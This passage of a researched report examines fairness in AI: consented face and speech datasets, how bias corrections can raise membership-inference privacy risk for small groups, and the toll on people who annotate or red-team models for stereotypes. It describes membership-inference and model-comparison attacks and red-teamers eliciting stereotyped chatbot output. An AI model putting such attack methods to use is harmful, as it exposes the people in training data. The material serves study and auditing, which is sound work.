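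Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then removes their pictures, replaces them with similar ones where it can, and tells everyone who downloaded the dataset to delete the old version. It won't keep anyone's data for more than 20 years. Withdrawal doesn't affect technology that others have already built with the pictures, and participants had to accept this when they signed.

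These protections also kept some people out. Participants had to pass a short English test. Sony excluded adults whose disability or illness might leave them unable to protect themselves from abuse. It also excluded residents of mainland China and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, perhaps because those four states have relatively strict rules on biometric or personal data. Because Sony withholds individual answers about disability, outsiders can't use them to check whether a system fails disabled people.

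The detailed descriptions let Xiang and colleagues look for the causes of gaps in accuracy as well as the gaps themselves. Three face-verification models, which judge whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she". The researchers traced this to greater variety in hairstyles. A developer could therefore make these models handle changes of hairstyle better instead of collecting more women's faces. Another model did poorly at outlining the facial features of older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair.

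The researchers also used the pictures to find stereotypes in BLIP-2, an image-and-text model from 2023. When they asked it what crime a pictured person had committed, its answers were toxic more often for people of African or Asian ancestry. Newer models have replaced BLIP-2, but the test still works.

FHIBE is for testing, and its terms forbid training AI on it except to develop methods of detecting or reducing bias. It also has too few images of small groups to test AI on them precisely. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. By the earlier formula, nine images give a margin of error of about ±33 percentage points, even if each shows a different person.

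Collecting images with consent on this scale was also expensive. Sony collected 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, and spent about $450,000 more on checks, legal work and a data platform. The total was about $74 for each image it published, excluding the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the project. A billion images at $10.75 each would cost nearly $11 billion. Paying people properly is therefore realistic for a test set, but much harder for a large model trained from scratch.

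Higher pay also attracted fraud. The recruiting companies offered more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit strangers' photographs. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images. It then searched by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14 of them online. At the same rate, the other 1,617 would include about 57 more. Some of these people may have posted their own pictures, but others may be in the dataset without knowing it.

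### Voices, signs and written language

Recordings of atypical speech can reveal a speaker's health as well as their identity. They can also help speakers directly by improving dictation and voice control, which are especially useful to people who have trouble typing. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois records people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and Down syndrome, with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A 2025 competition used more than 400 hours of its recordings, from over 500 people. The winning system got about 8% of words wrong, and 12 of the 22 teams beat a widely used general model, OpenAI's Whisper large-v2. An average like this can hide higher error rates for people whose speech is hardest to understand, so a team should also report results by severity.

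Sign-language data are harder to make anonymous because facial expressions carry grammar in sign languages, so blurring the face removes part of what the signer said. For FSboard, a dataset presented in 2025, Google researchers paid 147 Deaf signers to record more than 250 hours of video of themselves fingerspelling, or spelling out words letter by letter. The researchers' model used the positions of points on the hands, face and body, and its accuracy fell only gradually without the face and body points. A team that needs only fingerspelling may therefore be able to discard the face, but translating whole conversations requires much more information about the signer's face and body.

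A team collecting written language can reduce the work by choosing carefully what to ask for. SMOL, another Google dataset from 2025, includes professional translations of 863 English sentences into more than 100 under-represented languages. Researchers picked the sentences to cover thousands of the most common English words. Translating them exposes nothing about the translator's life, unlike scraping a small community's online conversations. But translations from English show little of how speakers joke, argue or talk about local matters. A team that wants to learn this needs writing from the community, and some communities will share it only under their own licences.

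### Can synthetic data replace people?

Artificial faces can be enough for some tasks. In 2021, Microsoft researchers generated 100,000 faces and used them to train software that locates features such as eyes and mouths. The software was about as accurate as software trained on real pictures. But the faces were based on scans of 511 real people. Xiang warns that a small set of scans may not capture human diversity, and that image generators usually need many real pictures to train on.

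Generators can also reproduce the gaps in those pictures. Huber, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition*, compared artificial face collections with the real ones they were based on. The two had a similar mix of genders, ethnicities and ages, and recognition models trained on the artificial faces had similar biases to a model trained on real ones. Stereotypes can carry over too. Xiang cites a study in which increasing the "attractiveness" setting on a picture of Barack Obama produced a young, blonde, white woman.

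Synthetic data are better for varying the appearance or surroundings of people already in a dataset than for adding people who are missing from it. If a face-verification model fails when women change their hair, a developer can generate images of the same consenting women with many hairstyles. But if the model was trained on very few Native American faces, the image generator probably was too. Similarly, software can add traffic noise to a recording of someone with cerebral palsy, but it needs recordings from many such speakers to learn how their speech varies. A team should test its model on real people from the group, whatever data it used for training.

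### Does better recognition help the group or make it easier to watch?

Before collecting data from an under-represented group, a team should ask who will decide when the system is used on members of that group, and who will benefit when it works.

| System | Who decides to use it | What better recognition does |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation for people with speech disabilities | The speaker | Lets them write and control devices |
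| Face unlocking on a phone | The owner, if a passcode also works | Saves time and keeps others out |
| Police face search | The police | Reduces false matches, but finds more of the people police are looking for |
| Software that labels faces by ethnicity for surveillance | The authorities | Makes the group easier to track |

The first two are good reasons to collect data, provided people agree freely, but the last is a reason to refuse, however well the team pays. Xiang describes Chinese start-ups that built software to identify ethnic minorities. Equal accuracy across groups would only have made that software more effective.

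Police face recognition is the difficult case because better accuracy can both expose members of a minority group and protect them. Suppose street cameras recognise a wanted member of the group 70% of the time, and retraining raises this to 90%. If the cameras fail independently, a wanted person who passes two a day will go unrecognised on 1% of days instead of 9%. Retraining may also reduce false matches, which protects people whom police have no reason to stop. Whether the group gains depends largely on whether the watchlist contains violent suspects or people such as protesters and undocumented immigrants, and police can change the list after volunteers have contributed their images.

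A team can often reduce false matches without making the group easier to find. Raising the match threshold, as described earlier, requires test results but no new training faces. So the team can recruit a limited number of volunteers for a test and tell them that the result may lead police to restrict or stop using the system. Asking for faces to train a better version is a separate request, which volunteers should be able to refuse.

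Developers often adapt one general model to many tasks, so a voice recording given to improve dictation could later help someone monitor phone calls. The terms of FHIBE, Sony's image dataset, forbid using it to evaluate law-enforcement tools, but Sony doesn't track how people use the pictures after downloading them. A team that can't control later uses should say so before anyone agrees to take part.

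## How correcting a model can expose people in its training data

Retraining a model to make fewer mistakes about a small group can make it easier to work out whose records it was trained on. Models are usually more confident about records from their training data than about new ones. In a membership inference attack, someone enters a person's details, sees how confident the model is in the correct answer, and uses this to guess whether the model was trained on that person's record. The harm depends on what the data were about. A correct guess reveals almost nothing if the data came from a random sample of taxpayers, but if they came from people charged with crimes, it reveals that the person was once charged.

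### Why small groups are easier to expose

Suppose a simple model predicts a person's income as the average for their group. Adding one person's record moves the average a tenth of the way towards that person's income if the group then has 10 members, but only a thousandth of the way if it has 1,000. The smaller the group, the more the model's predictions depend on each member.

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, the July 2026 study by Suleymanov and colleagues, derives a similar result for more complex models:

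$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{n_g}\,\nabla s(x_i)^{\top} H_g^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_i)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how much the model's score for person $i$ changes because their record was in the training data, and $n_g$ is the number of training records from their group. The gradient $\nabla \ell(z_i)$ measures how much the model's error on that person's record changes when its parameters change, and $\nabla s(x_i)$ measures how much their score changes. $H_g$ measures how sharply the error on the group's records rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The formula assumes that each group's records mostly affect their own part of the model. It is also an approximation that is less accurate for large neural networks.

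A correction can add to this effect by requiring the model to fit the group more closely. If the group's records share a pattern, the model can learn it and also become more accurate for new people. But the model may have to memorise individual records to meet the requirement if the group is too small or too varied.

Researchers measure the privacy risk of a group as the average of two success rates:

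$$\text{risk}_g = \frac{\text{share of members identified} + \text{share of non-members identified}}{2}$$

Suppose an attacker tries to guess who is a member, meaning a person whose records were in the training data. A group's risk is the average of the attacker's accuracy on its members and on its non-members, so a risk of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than tossing a coin. If the attacker is right about 70% of members and 60% of non-members in a small group, that group's risk is 0.65. If the figures for a large group are 52% and 50%, its risk is 0.51. The disparity, which is the highest group risk minus the lowest, is 0.14.

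Even a risk of 0.65 doesn't let an attacker be sure that any particular person was in the training data. If the small group has 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, the attacker would correctly flag 70 of those 100 but wrongly flag 3,960 others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged people would be members. Researchers therefore also report how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags only one non-member in 1,000.

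### Equalising error rates can raise the risk

In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) compared ordinary models with models that had to make errors at nearly the same rate in two groups. They split each group by people's true outcome, favourable or unfavourable, which gave four subgroups.

The experiment began with 2,500 artificial records. The smallest subgroup made up 2% of them, so a model had only about 25 of its records to learn from. The correction raised accuracy on those training records from 48% to 81%, but on new records from the same subgroup only from 42% to 54%, so much of the improvement was memorisation. The subgroup's privacy risk rose from 0.61 to 0.68, while the risk in the other three subgroups changed by 0.013 at most. One record's risk rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

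Chang and Shokri then trained decision trees on three real datasets. A decision tree classifies people through a series of yes-or-no questions. The table shows some of the subgroups.

| Data | Subgroup | Share of data | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | Under 25, favourable outcome | 0.7% | 0.645 | 0.707 |
| Law school | Non-White, unfavourable outcome | 2.3% | 0.726 | 0.745 |
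| Law school | White, unfavourable outcome | 2.7% | 0.711 | 0.818 |
| Law school | White, favourable outcome | 81.5% | 0.510 | 0.515 |

The risk rose most among White law students with the unfavourable outcome. Chang and Shokri write that corrections expose "unprivileged" subgroups most, by which they mean the subgroups that the original model served worst. These don't always belong to a minority group. In one subgroup of the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS, the risk fell slightly.

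The White law students gained almost no accuracy in return for the extra exposure. The original model made correct predictions for 10.8% of new students in their subgroup, and the corrected model did so for 11.8%. For non-White students with the unfavourable outcome, accuracy on new cases fell from 28.6% to 23.3%. The corrected model's error rates were almost exactly equal on its training data, so a team that checked fairness only on those data would have thought the correction had worked.

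The risk was higher with more complex trees. For the same White students, the correction raised it from 0.56 to 0.58 in trees up to 5 levels deep, and from 0.87 to 0.96 in trees up to 15 levels deep. The risk fell as the training set grew. Collecting more data from a group can therefore lower each member's risk, although it puts more members' records into the training set.

A team can also equalise error rates without fitting the small group more closely. Chang and Shokri tried this by adjusting the model's outputs after training. In the artificial data, this lowered the worst-served subgroup's risk from 0.64 to 0.55. But it hardly improved the model's accuracy for that subgroup, and instead cut accuracy for the corresponding majority subgroup from 85% to 48%.

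### Comparing the biased and corrected models

Later tests on neural networks seemed at first to show the opposite. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied models that answer yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces, such as whether the person is smiling. In one test, correcting the model cut the gap in error rates between women and men from 21.7 to 5.6. It also cut the accuracy of an ordinary membership attack from 59.8% to 53.2%, because the corrected model was less confident about most of its training pictures.

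But an attacker who compared the answers of the original and corrected models correctly guessed whether someone's picture was in the training data 60.6% of the time. This was possible because correcting the model had changed its confidence differently for training pictures than for new ones.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, extended this work to attacks that guess a sensitive trait. Someone who saw only the original smile detector's answers could correctly guess a person's gender 56.5% of the time. This fell to 47.5% with only the corrected model's answers, but rose to 75.2% with both models' answers. Gender is usually visible in a photograph, so the result would matter more for a trait that isn't, if comparing the models revealed it equally well.

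Comparing the original and corrected models helped the attacker less in detecting membership in the training data. The comparison was 60.6% accurate, against 59.8% for the original model alone. In a stricter test, where the attacker could wrongly flag only one non-member in 1,000, the comparison identified 1.2% of members, against 0.6% for the original model and 0.2% for the corrected one.

An attacker doesn't need inside access for this comparison, because anyone who saved a model's answers before a correction can compare them with the new ones. Withdrawing the old version won't erase those saved answers. A company can make the comparison harder by giving only a final answer or by rounding the confidence scores, but some users need precise scores, such as a doctor who may use them to choose a treatment.

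These attack results are averages over everyone, which may hide what happened to the smaller group. In the 2025 tests, nine tenths of the training pictures showed one group. Suppose an attack's accuracy fell from 60% to 52% for that group and rose from 60% to 65% for the other. The weighted average would still fall, from 60% to 53.3%. So the two papers' results don't refute Chang and Shokri's finding that corrections can expose small subgroups.

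### Five corrections compared by subgroup

Suleymanov and colleagues measured subgroups separately. They tested five corrections on one artificial dataset and six real ones, including bank, medical, law-school and criminal-justice records. They used single decision trees, random forests (which combine the answers of many trees) and small neural networks, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

| Correction | How it works | Effect on privacy risk |
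|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Gives some training records more weight | Small but fairly steady reductions |
| Synthetic records | Balances outcomes between groups with artificial records | Reductions in bank and COMPAS data, but increases in some neural networks |
| Editing features | Makes the other facts in a record less revealing of the person's group | Sometimes up, sometimes down |
| Training constraint | Limits gaps between groups while the model learns | Largest reductions in random forests, but poor results in single trees and neural networks |
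| Changing outputs | Adjusts predictions after training | Risk close to 0.5, but large and unpredictable changes in accuracy |

Chang and Shokri used the training constraint on single trees, where it mostly raised the risk. The two studies' findings are therefore more consistent than their headline conclusions suggest, and a team can't assume that a correction safe in one type of model will be safe in another.

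The smallest subgroups remained the most exposed whichever correction the researchers applied, so a subgroup's size predicted its exposure more reliably than the type of correction did. In the bank and medical data, leakage also depended on the type of model, and was generally lowest for neural networks, higher for single trees, and highest for random forests.

The corrections changed overall accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, but accuracy for individual subgroups changed by as much as 33. In one test on the bank data, adding synthetic records cut accuracy from 58% to 35% for people under 25 with the favourable outcome. Adjusting the outputs cut accuracy from 82% to 47% for those in the same age group with the unfavourable outcome. A privacy risk of 0.5 does little for people whom the model now serves badly.

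### Training with noise

Differential privacy, which adds noise to protect survey answers and published totals, can also limit what a model reveals about its training data. The usual method for neural networks works in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of $B$ records and calculates $g_i$, the change to the model that would best fit record $i$. It then combines them:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

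The fraction shrinks any change larger than a limit $C$, so no single record can change the model very much. The last term adds random noise in proportion to $C$. The computer updates the model with the result, $\tilde{g}$, and takes the next batch.

Both parts of the method can hurt small groups. A model usually fits rare kinds of record worst, so those records would change it most, and the limit reduces their effect most. As with published counts, the noise is the same size for every group. If it is typically as strong as the effect of 10 records, it is a hundredth as strong as the combined effect of 1,000 similar records but half as strong as that of 20.

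In the July 2026 tests, this kind of training brought privacy risk to within 0.02 of random guessing for most subgroups, with or without a correction for bias. But the models lost nearly all their accuracy for some subgroups. The table shows how accuracy changed when the researchers added differential privacy to random forests not corrected for bias.

| Data | Disadvantaged group, unfavourable outcome | Advantaged group, unfavourable outcome | Disadvantaged group, favourable outcome | Advantaged group, favourable outcome |
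|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (age) | +14 points | +3 points | −55 points | −43 points |
| COMPAS (race) | +12 points | +10 points | −35 points | −28 points |
| Medical (race) | +3 points | +7 points | −32 points | −38 points |

Accuracy for many of these subgroups fell far below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question, although the paper describes some of them as near-random. In the bank and medical data, the model was right less than 5% of the time for people with the favourable outcome, while its accuracy rose for people with the unfavourable one. The noise probably wiped out most of what the model had learned, so that it gave nearly everyone the unfavourable answer.

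Accuracy fell for people with the favourable outcome in both the advantaged and the disadvantaged groups. In the bank data, it fell 43 points for people over 25 with that outcome and rose 14 points for people under 25 with the unfavourable one, even though the older subgroup was much larger. The theory that noise harms small groups most therefore explains only part of the results. It fits the artificial data better, where accuracy fell 24 points for the smallest subgroup, which still wasn't fully protected from the attack.

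A model like this can easily pass a fairness test. If it turns down nearly everyone, the gap between groups shrinks, although nobody is better off. An auditor who saw only the smaller gap and the lower privacy risk would think the noise had improved both fairness and privacy.

The formal guarantee behind these results was often weak. The neural networks used $\varepsilon = 8$, and some random forests used $\varepsilon = 50$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the guarantee alone would allow an ideal attacker to be right more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$. The low measured risk therefore shows that these particular attacks failed, but a better attack might succeed.

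### Should a fairness measure include privacy cost?

Usual fairness measures compare outcomes between groups and ignore how much of each group's data a model reveals. In *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, Rakshit Naidu proposes to combine the two in a privacy-cost equity ratio:

$$\text{PCER}_g = \frac{R_g}{\max(\delta_g,\ \eta)}, \qquad \delta_g = \max(0,\ \text{training accuracy}_g - \text{test accuracy}_g)$$

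$R_g$ is the share of group $g$ that gets a positive prediction, such as "will repay the loan". The overfitting gap, $\delta_g$, is how much more accurate the model is on the group's training records than on new ones, and is a rough measure of memorisation. The small constant $\eta$, usually 0.001, prevents division by zero. Naidu counts a system as fair if the ratio is the same for both groups, so a more exposed group should get more benefit.

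One of Naidu's tests used online biographies of professors and nurses. The model predicted "professor", the higher-status label, for 86% of the men and 33% of the women. Much of that difference came from the data, since more of the men really were professors. The model's overfitting gap was 0.029 for men and 0.045 for women, so the women's records were more exposed. Dividing the share labeled "professor" by the overfitting gap gives a ratio of about 29 for men and 7.5 for women.

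The idea that exposure is a burden is sound, and $\delta_g$ is easy to calculate because it needs no simulated attack. In 32 of 36 comparisons, it identified the same disadvantaged group as a direct attack did. But it sets an upper limit only for one simple attack. That attack did only slightly better than guessing in these tests, and stronger attacks may reveal more.

Dividing benefit by exposure causes more serious problems. When both overfitting gaps are close to zero, a trivial difference between them can change the ratio greatly. Naidu found no reliable difference between groups in census data on 50,000 people. In the COMPAS data, African Americans had almost the same exposure as other people, with an average gap of 0.0065 for both at $\varepsilon = 5$, although the paper reports that they were both more exposed and worse treated. The difference in the ratio came mostly from how often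 the model predicted that African Americans would reoffend.

The ratio is also misleading when a positive prediction is harmful, as it is in COMPAS. Suppose a model flags 40% of each of two groups as likely to reoffend, and the overfitting gaps are 0.01 and 0.02. The ratios are 40 and 20. A lower ratio now suggests less harm, so the second group appears better off even though the model reveals more of its data.

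A company could even equalise the ratios by exposing the better-off group more. On one income dataset, the ratios for White and non-White people were closest when Naidu trained the model without differential privacy. The people exposed are also often not the ones who benefit. Approving more loans for new applicants does not help past customers whose records the model exposes. Naidu presents the ratio as one ethical position among several and as a diagnostic tool. Reporting benefit and exposure side by side would give readers the same information without suggesting that one makes up for the other.

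### How far the results apply to language models

Most of this evidence comes from models that choose between two answers based on a table of facts or a photograph. Chatbots learn from far more data, and teams use other methods to correct stereotypes in them.

In *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*, Matzken, Eger and Habernal (2023) further trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on about 3.6 million sentences from free online books. To reduce gender stereotypes, they added copies of the text with words such as "he" and "she" swapped. An attack then identified 7.6% of the training sentences, compared with 6.0% without the swapped copies. Combining the copies with differential privacy reduced this to 2.9%.

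This is weak evidence that the correction increased exposure. The researchers set the attack to wrongly flag up to 10% of the sentences that were not in the training data, and random guessing at that rate would find about 10% of the training sentences. The attack seems to have done no better than guessing on any version of the model. Differential privacy may also have protected the books mainly by stopping the model from learning much from them. The version with differential privacy alone scored almost the same on stereotypes and language ability as GPT-2 did before the extra training. Gender is also a poor test of what happens to small groups, because women and men are both large groups.

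Newer attacks are much stronger. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that identified 14.0% of the training data in a test that allowed one false alarm per 1,000, compared with 1.8% for earlier methods. The attack uses the words a model predicts wrongly, because even there the model gives the correct word a higher probability if the text was in its training data. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, an attack with these rates would correctly flag 14 of the 100 members and wrongly flag about 10 other people. More than half of those flagged would be members, which is enough to put someone at real risk.

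*Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests that small groups are more exposed in language models too. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model. The researchers tested six unlearning methods on models including GPT-2 and Llama-2, and found that standard tests understated how much the models still revealed about minority records, by at least 20% in almost all cases. A company that promises to remove people's data from a model when they withdraw consent should test the removal on records from small groups, not only on a random sample.

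The basic mechanism probably carries over to language models, since they can also memorise rare text. The ranking of the five corrections probably doesn't, because several of them balance yes-or-no outcomes. The danger is likely to be greatest when a company trains a chatbot further on a small collection of text from one community, such as transcripts from a support service. Telling the chatbot in its instructions to avoid stereotypes shouldn't cause extra memorisation, because it involves no new training.

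### What an auditor should report for each group

An auditor should publish each group's figures from before and after a correction, and split the groups by true outcome where there are enough people. The table shows a hypothetical audit that uses the risks from the start of this section.

| | Small group, before | Small group, after | Large group, before | Large group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
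| Training records | 200 | 200 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Accuracy on training records | 75% | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| Accuracy on new people | 70% | 72% | 89% | 88% |
| Attacker right about members | 60% | 70% | 52% | 52% |
| Attacker right about non-members | 56% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Privacy risk | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

On the training records, the correction appears to have nearly closed the gap between the groups. For new people, it reduced the gap only from 19 points to 16, while the small group's privacy risk rose by 0.07. The team should try another correction, perhaps a simpler model or reweighing, before accepting this one. If nothing else works, it should ask members of the group whether the smaller gap is worth the added privacy risk, because they would bear both the errors and any leak.

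The auditor should fit the attack to each group separately. In Chang and Shokri's artificial data, the smallest subgroup's measured risk in the corrected model was 0.61 when the attack used one cut-off for everyone and 0.69 when it used a separate cut-off for each subgroup. The auditor should also report the share of members that the attack finds at one false alarm per 1,000, and the result of comparing the model with any earlier version that outsiders could have used. If the team trained with differential privacy, the report should include the value of $\varepsilon$ and the accuracy for each outcome, since average accuracy can be high even when the model gives everyone the same answer.

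These figures are also uncertain for small groups. With 200 members, the 70% success rate has a margin of error of about ±6 points, so the auditor should repeat the training several times and report how much the results vary. The auditor also has to try the attack on people from the same group whose records were not used in training, which means setting aside some of the group's records or asking more people in the group for data.

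## The work of recognising stereotypes: annotation, red-teaming and complaints

Even when a test for stereotypes needs no personal data from users, it needs people to decide what counts as a stereotype and to judge what a model writes. Developers often ask members of the stereotyped group to do this, who then have to read stereotypes about their own group over and over.

People help recognise stereotypes at several stages. Before a test, they supply stereotypes for a benchmark, a fixed set of items that researchers can run on many models. During testing, annotators label the model's outputs, for example as stereotyped or harmless, and red-teamers try to make the model produce harmful ones. After release, users report bad answers, or appeal when a filter blocks language their community uses.

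### Supplying stereotypes for a benchmark

Virginia Felkner and colleagues built WinoQueer, a benchmark they published in 2023, from a survey of LGBTQ+ people about the stereotypes that harm them. They turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair make the same claim, but one is about, say, a bisexual person and the other about a straight person. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the sentence about the LGBTQ+ person more probable:

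$$B = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[s(q_i) > s(h_i)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $q_i$ and $h_i$ are the two sentences in pair $i$, and $s$ measures how probable a sentence is under the model. A model with no preference scores 50.

This burden is fairly light, because people describe stereotypes they already know, they don't have to read a model's version of them, and researchers can reuse the answers. A similar project in India, published by Sunipa Dev and colleagues in 2023, added more than 1,000 stereotypes to those researchers had already recorded there. Lists written in the United States tend to miss prejudices about caste, for example.

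Like prompt tests, though, a benchmark covers only what its makers thought of. A developer can also train a model to avoid the published items. WinoQueer's score requires a model's word probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. So teams still need people to read what models write.

### Do the judges need to belong to the group?

Many researchers assume that members of a group (the in-group) notice stereotypes that other people (the out-group) miss. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *STAR*. They paid 313 people in the United States to red-team a language model or judge the results, and collected 8,360 conversations. In some, the red-teamer had to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race or gender. Members of the targeted group normally judged these conversations, but out-group members also judged some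 for comparison.

| | In-group | Out-group | Chance of so large a gap if there were no real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who said the model broke the hate-speech rule | 50% | 41% | Under 1% |
| Judges who said it broke the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| Red-teamers who got the model to break the rule they were targeting | 26% | 29% | 30% |

The paper's text gives a larger gap for the two rules combined (45% against 30%), but its tables show the out-group figure as 38% or 39%.

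In-group judges were clearly stricter about hate speech. The result for stereotypes is inconclusive and does not show that both groups judge alike. Based on the published figures, the in-group's true rate for stereotypes could be from about 4 points below the out-group's to 10 points above it, a range that includes the 9-point gap for hate speech. Most conversations also had judges from only one group, so part of either gap could come from differences between the conversations.

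The judges' written reasons suggest that in-group members more often marked down indirect references to their group and "positive" stereotypes, while out-group members more often objected when the model let a user's prejudiced remark pass. Out-group members were also more easily satisfied by a disclaimer.

Belonging to a group may also matter less than thinking about one's own experience while judging. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, had 104 people in the United States and Canada each rate ten posts about immigration, religion or gender. The researchers chose posts that contained no slurs or open insults but that someone with direct experience might read differently. They recruited half the participants for relevant experience, such as having migrated. Separately, they had 60 of the 104 talk to a chatbot about their own lives before rating. The chatbot turned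 each conversation into a short personal account, which the participant could reread while rating.

The people recruited for their experience didn't rate the posts as significantly more harmful than the others did. But people who had talked about their lives gave significantly higher harm ratings than those who hadn't, with an average of 3.12 on a five-point scale compared with 2.78. They also called 17.3% of posts "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5% among those who hadn't talked about their lives.

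They also disagreed with each other more. The researchers measured this with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who chose rating $k$. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 2.32 when people split evenly across the five ratings. The conversation raised it from 1.88 to 2.05. Munir and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot hadn't simply taught people to call posts harmful, because then they would have agreed more. That is suggestive, but people can also respond to the same hint to different degrees.

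The recruitment was also crude. Any woman counted as having relevant experience for posts about gender and sexuality, so the study provides little evidence on whether, for example, transgender people are better judges of posts about transgender people.

The conversation may help a team get more from each annotator, but it also made the work more demanding. The median session lasted 51 minutes instead of 44, and several participants disclosed discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility.

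Neither study had an independent record of which outputs were really stereotyped, so stricter judges aren't necessarily more accurate. Another reason to ask group members, according to Weidinger and colleagues, is that the people an insult affects should have the most say about it. That argument holds even if group members notice no more than anyone else.

Annotators from a targeted group have little influence if other annotators outvote them. If 10% of annotators belong to the group and three annotators, chosen at random, vote on each output, group members will be in the majority for only 2.8% of outputs. In *STAR*, two judges rated each conversation and explained their ratings. When the ratings were far apart, a third person, normally also from the targeted group, read both explanations before giving a verdict.

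Matching judges to groups also puts more work on each member of a small group. About 176 of the participants in *STAR* were women and about six were non-binary. For equal numbers of judgements about the two groups, each non-binary person would have had to make about 29 times as many as each woman. The researchers couldn't recruit as many non-binary people as they had planned, and the model was tested less for that group.

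### What 45 minutes of red-teaming did to 20 people

Red-teaming is harder on people than labelling, because red-teamers have to get the model to produce an insult before they judge it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of red-teaming on 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans regard people from these universities as less able, and the prejudice affects hiring, dating and marriage.

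The researchers advertised the risk of offensive content, and 117 people volunteered. Applicants described their experience of the stereotype and filled in a questionnaire about trauma. The researchers excluded seven people whose answers suggested a risk of re-traumatisation and gave them information about counselling. The 20 people they selected each received $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or $15 to $19 an hour.

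Each session included 45 minutes of red-teaming with a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Participants could stop at any time and keep their full payment, and one stopped ten minutes early. Together they made 82 attempts to get stereotyped output, and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

They answered the same psychological questionnaires before and after the task. The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. For the last two rows of the table, it is derived from the published test statistics.

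| Measure | Change | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | Yes |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | Yes |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 | Yes |
| Esteem for one's group | Fell | 0.47 | Barely |
| Personal self-esteem | Fell slightly | 0.27 | No |
| Positive emotions | Hardly changed | 0.09 | No |

If the changes followed a bell curve, an effect size of 1.08 would mean that distress rose in about 86% of people. The effect size shows how consistent the rise was, but not how severe it was or how long it lasted.

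Kim and colleagues conclude that the task hurt people's view of their group but not their view of themselves. The evidence for that contrast is weak. With 20 people, an effect has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, so the fall in group esteem was only just significant, and the study could have missed a moderate fall in self-esteem.

Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's claims instead of disputing them. Others felt ashamed or drained, or feared for their future. Some participants took the chatbot's answers as society's hidden opinion, and one said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

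Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. They described feeling proud when an attempt succeeded, curious about how the model would respond, and relieved to discuss a prejudice that Koreans seldom talk about openly. Longer sessions may still be unsafe, since someone can find a task worthwhile and be hurt by it.

Several people were comforted when the chatbot refused to insult them. But one person who never got a chatbot to call them inferior felt ashamed of having tried repeatedly.

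When a chatbot presented a demeaning claim as a statistical fact, many participants made themselves rate the answer as safe, even though it hurt them, because they wanted to be objective. Members of the stereotyped group can therefore miss stereotypes too, especially ones that sound factual.

The study had no control group, such as outsiders doing the same task or group members doing a neutral one, so it's unclear how much of the distress came from being the target. Some could have come from reading abuse of any kind, or from answering questions about stigma twice in an afternoon. The researchers also didn't repeat the questionnaires later. They had screened out the people most at risk and watched the rest closely, so ordinary workers might fare worse.

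### Who gets this work and what they know beforehand

Commercial red-teamers often have much less protection. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Students, recent graduates and interns often did this work. On one government project, six junior red-teamers tested a system that 17 senior engineers were defending. Another team consisted of four part-time interns. Most employers offered no formal psychological support.

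One interviewee said his boss had hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, and another said managers had ordered his team to stop after it found a serious flaw. In such cases, red-teamers can bear the distress of the work without anyone fixing the flaw they found.

Ren and colleagues also report that employers moved women into checking AI-generated pornography after men complained about the effect on their own health and sex lives. This account comes mainly from one engineer, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women. Most of the interviewees worked on other harms, so the study is better evidence about conditions in red-teaming generally than about who tests for stereotypes.

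Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, warn that companies may rely unfairly on minority employees to make up for a lack of diversity in their red teams. Staff may not be able to refuse such a request, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from complaining in public. The essay, by Microsoft researchers, presents no new data, so it can't show how common this is.

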